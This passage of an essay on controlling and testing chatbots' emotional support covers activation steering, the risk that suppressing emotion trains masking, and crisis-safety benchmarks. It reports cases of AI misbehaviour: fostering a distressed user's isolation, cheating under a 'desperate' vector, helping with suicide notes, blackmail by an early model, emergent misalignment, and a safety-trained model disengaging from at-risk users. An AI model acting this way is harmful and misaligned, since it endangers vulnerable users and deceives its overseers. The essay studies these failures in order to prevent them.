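A related method deals with long emotional conversations, which can push a model away from its usual Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues, who identified the Assistant Axis, set a floor on how far the model can drift:

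h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor. If h·v is 7 and τ is 5, nothing changes. If h·v falls to 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which brings h·v back to 5. In one test, a simulated user in distress asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it could be just the two of them forever. Without the floor, the model replied that it wanted to be the user's "only connection". With the floor, it stayed friendly and warned against isolation. Lambert reports fewer harmful replies with little loss of ability.

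Steering acts on the trained network, so it can work whether a trait came from pretraining, raters or a written plan, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

### The risk of hiding emotion

A developer worried about emotional attachment might train its model to show no emotion. Anthropic warns that this may leave the internal representations of emotion in place and teach the model to mask them, "a form of learned deception" that could spread to other behaviour. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that if a model has learned from human text to expect emotion in a certain situation, training it to deny having any might teach it that the Assistant conceals things.

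These are predictions, and neither post reports training a model to suppress emotion and then finding more deception. The nearest evidence is that Claude sometimes cheated under the "desperate" vector while writing calmly, but that doesn't show that training for calm produces such a gap between wording and internal state. Researchers could test the warning by training one copy of a model to express no emotion, then comparing its emotion vectors and honesty with those of a copy without that training.

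The warning also applies to the model's expressions of its own emotion. Training a chatbot to stop promising people that they will be fine should make it more honest, and doesn't require it to hide anything.

### System prompts

Changing the system prompt is the quickest way to control supportive behaviour, and the natural one when a business specified the behaviour there. In April 2025, OpenAI used a system prompt to reduce ChatGPT's flattery within hours. But Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that a character set this way can disappear when a user tells the model to stop playing a role, and a lonely user may well ask a chatbot to stop sounding like a company. A system prompt is therefore a reasonable first fix while the developer works on a more lasting one.

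### What current tests measure

These controls are of little use unless someone checks the results. Most published tests of emotional support focus on crises, and developers produced many of the figures themselves.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later described work with mental health experts on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That improvement is smaller than most of the compliance figures imply,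 though the two comparisons may not have involved the same versions.

In an addendum to GPT-5's safety report, OpenAI compares the October version with the one from 15 August, using language models to grade the evaluations. OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer on 15 August. Including the cooler version from a week earlier would have helped to show whether the added warmth had increased emotional reliance.

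According to a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, summarised by Digital Trends, OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The company worked with 170 mental health professionals in 2025 and later consulted more than 80 licensed experts. Their advice shaped a new benchmark that also covers everyday stress and relationships, and checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help.

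A per-response compliance rate can make a model seem more reliable than it is over a long conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have no failures 82% of the time at 99% compliance (0.99²⁰) and 5% of the time at 86%. Real failures probably cluster, because a model that has gone wrong once may continue in the same way, so more conversations would have no failures and a few would go very badly. Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If each of them received a single reply, a 1% failure rate would mean 12,000 failures a week. OpenAI's simulations may be harder than ordinary conversations, in which case the true number would be lower. The compliance rates are also measured against OpenAI's own policies, so a reply that follows a bad policy counts as a success.

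Outside researchers have found improvement as well. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly combined help and harm, such as advice to seek support followed by the farewell note, which a test that only checked for a hotline number would pass.

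Transluce ran the study itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns to make the simulated users more realistic. This probably improved the simulations, but it also means that outsiders depend on the companies to describe what real users are like.

Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. 404 Media describes what appears to be the same study, in which the safer models became more cautious as a delusional conversation went on. The newest GPT model and Claude did best, and Grok and Gemini did worst. Such large differences between companies suggest that dangerous agreement in long conversations is avoidable.

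Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was indirect or developed slowly.

Safety training might also make a model engage less with people who need support. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk, contrary to good clinical practice. A developer who counted only harmful sentences would miss this, because a model that says less has fewer chances to say something harmful.

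### Reducing false reassurance about a symptom

Suppose a user writes, "My chest has felt tight since this morning and I'm terrified. It's just stress, isn't it?" The chatbot answers, "That sounds really frightening, but it's only stress, so try to relax." Its developer wants to keep the sympathy and remove the unfounded reassurance. A better reply would call the experience frightening, say that a chatbot can't rule out a heart problem, and tell the user to call emergency services now.

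The developer first needs a test that scores the two halves separately. It could write many symptom messages, some urgent and some minor, with matched versions that vary whether the user expresses fear and whether they suggest it's nothing. Doctors would decide beforehand how urgent each case is. The developer could borrow parts of existing medical tests. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with marking schemes written by physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). A study of ChatGPT Health at Mount Sinai in New York, described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, varied each case in 16 ways, including whether the patient played down the symptoms, and used guidelines from 56 medical societies to determine the right level of care.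 It found that suicide-crisis alerts were inconsistent even when users gave specific plans for self-harm. Nobody appears to have published a test of false reassurance by itself.

Next, the developer should find out where the habit comes from. If it disappears without the system prompt, rewriting the prompt may be enough. If annotators preferred soothing answers to accurate ones, the preference data needs correcting, and the obvious correction could easily make the chatbot cold. Suppose the reward model scores replies as

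r = aA + bR

where A is 1 if the reply acknowledges the fear and R is 1 if it gives unfounded reassurance. If annotators mark a cold, correct reply as better than a kind, false one, the comparison only shows that a + b is below zero. The reward model can satisfy that by making a negative, which penalises kindness. If both replies acknowledge the fear and only one gives false reassurance, the comparison is about b alone. The developer should also include minor symptoms for which reassurance is right, or the model may learn never to reassure anyone.

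The same matching would produce a more precise persona vector. If the developer subtracted the average activation for kind, careful replies from the average for kind, falsely reassuring ones, the kindness would mostly cancel out. The developer could use this vector to screen training data for false comfort before training.

These invented results show why one measure isn't enough.

| Measure | Before | Cold correction | Matched correction |
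|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance, urgent symptoms | 20% | 3% | 4% |
| Fear acknowledged | 90% | 40% | 88% |
| Justified reassurance, minor symptoms | 80% | 25% | 76% |
| Minor symptoms sent to emergency care | 5% | 35% | 7% |

The cold correction performs best on false reassurance, the main measure. But it would also send many people with bruises to emergency departments, and frightened users might stop asking. The matched correction scores one point worse on that measure and avoids nearly all of these problems.

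Other side effects appear only in longer conversations. Frightened users ask repeatedly, as Bowen Wan reportedly did, so the developer should check whether the model maintains its position on the tenth request. The developer should check whether the model still invites the person to keep talking, given the result for OLMo, and whether its accuracy falls for sad users, as it did after warmth training. Steering a model to be calmer about symptoms might also make it less careful about them, although nobody has tested this. Claude's "afraid" vector responds to dangerous doses of a painkiller, and weakening its "nervous" vector made an early version more likely to blackmail.

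Finally, the developer should set binding limits for release before seeing the test results. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, and the company launched it anyway. The developer should also test enough cases to check whether the model meets the limits, since no failures in 300 urgent messages would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

### Whether emergent means unpredictable

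Behaviour that nobody planned can still be predicted and controlled. Gemma's distress was presumably unplanned, yet Soligo and colleagues measured it, identified the training stage that had increased it and nearly eliminated it. Developers can also make forecasts before training, using projection differences or the strength of a candidate inoculation prompt. These forecasts are imperfect. The correlation of 0.57 that Wichers and colleagues found for sycophancy accounts for only about a third of the variation between prompts.

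The first appearance of a behaviour is much harder to predict. Tan and colleagues trained models on odd but harmless tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became broadly misaligned. Few people would have predicted this. Once the researchers knew about the effect, they substantially reduced it with the same one-line prompt that had worked for insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The effect was a surprise in 2025, but developers who read the paper can now test for it.

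Users will keep finding situations that no test includes. While Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce was working on the study, a friend showed her suicide fiction Claude had been writing, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. She told Axios that failures will always happen and that the answer is to anticipate them, not to build a perfect model.

Developers also can't predict individual replies with certainty, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A developer may know that about one reply in a hundred will give false comfort, but not which users will receive those replies. Knowing the rate is enough to decide whether to release the model and to justify monitoring conversations where a bad reply could lead to someone's death.
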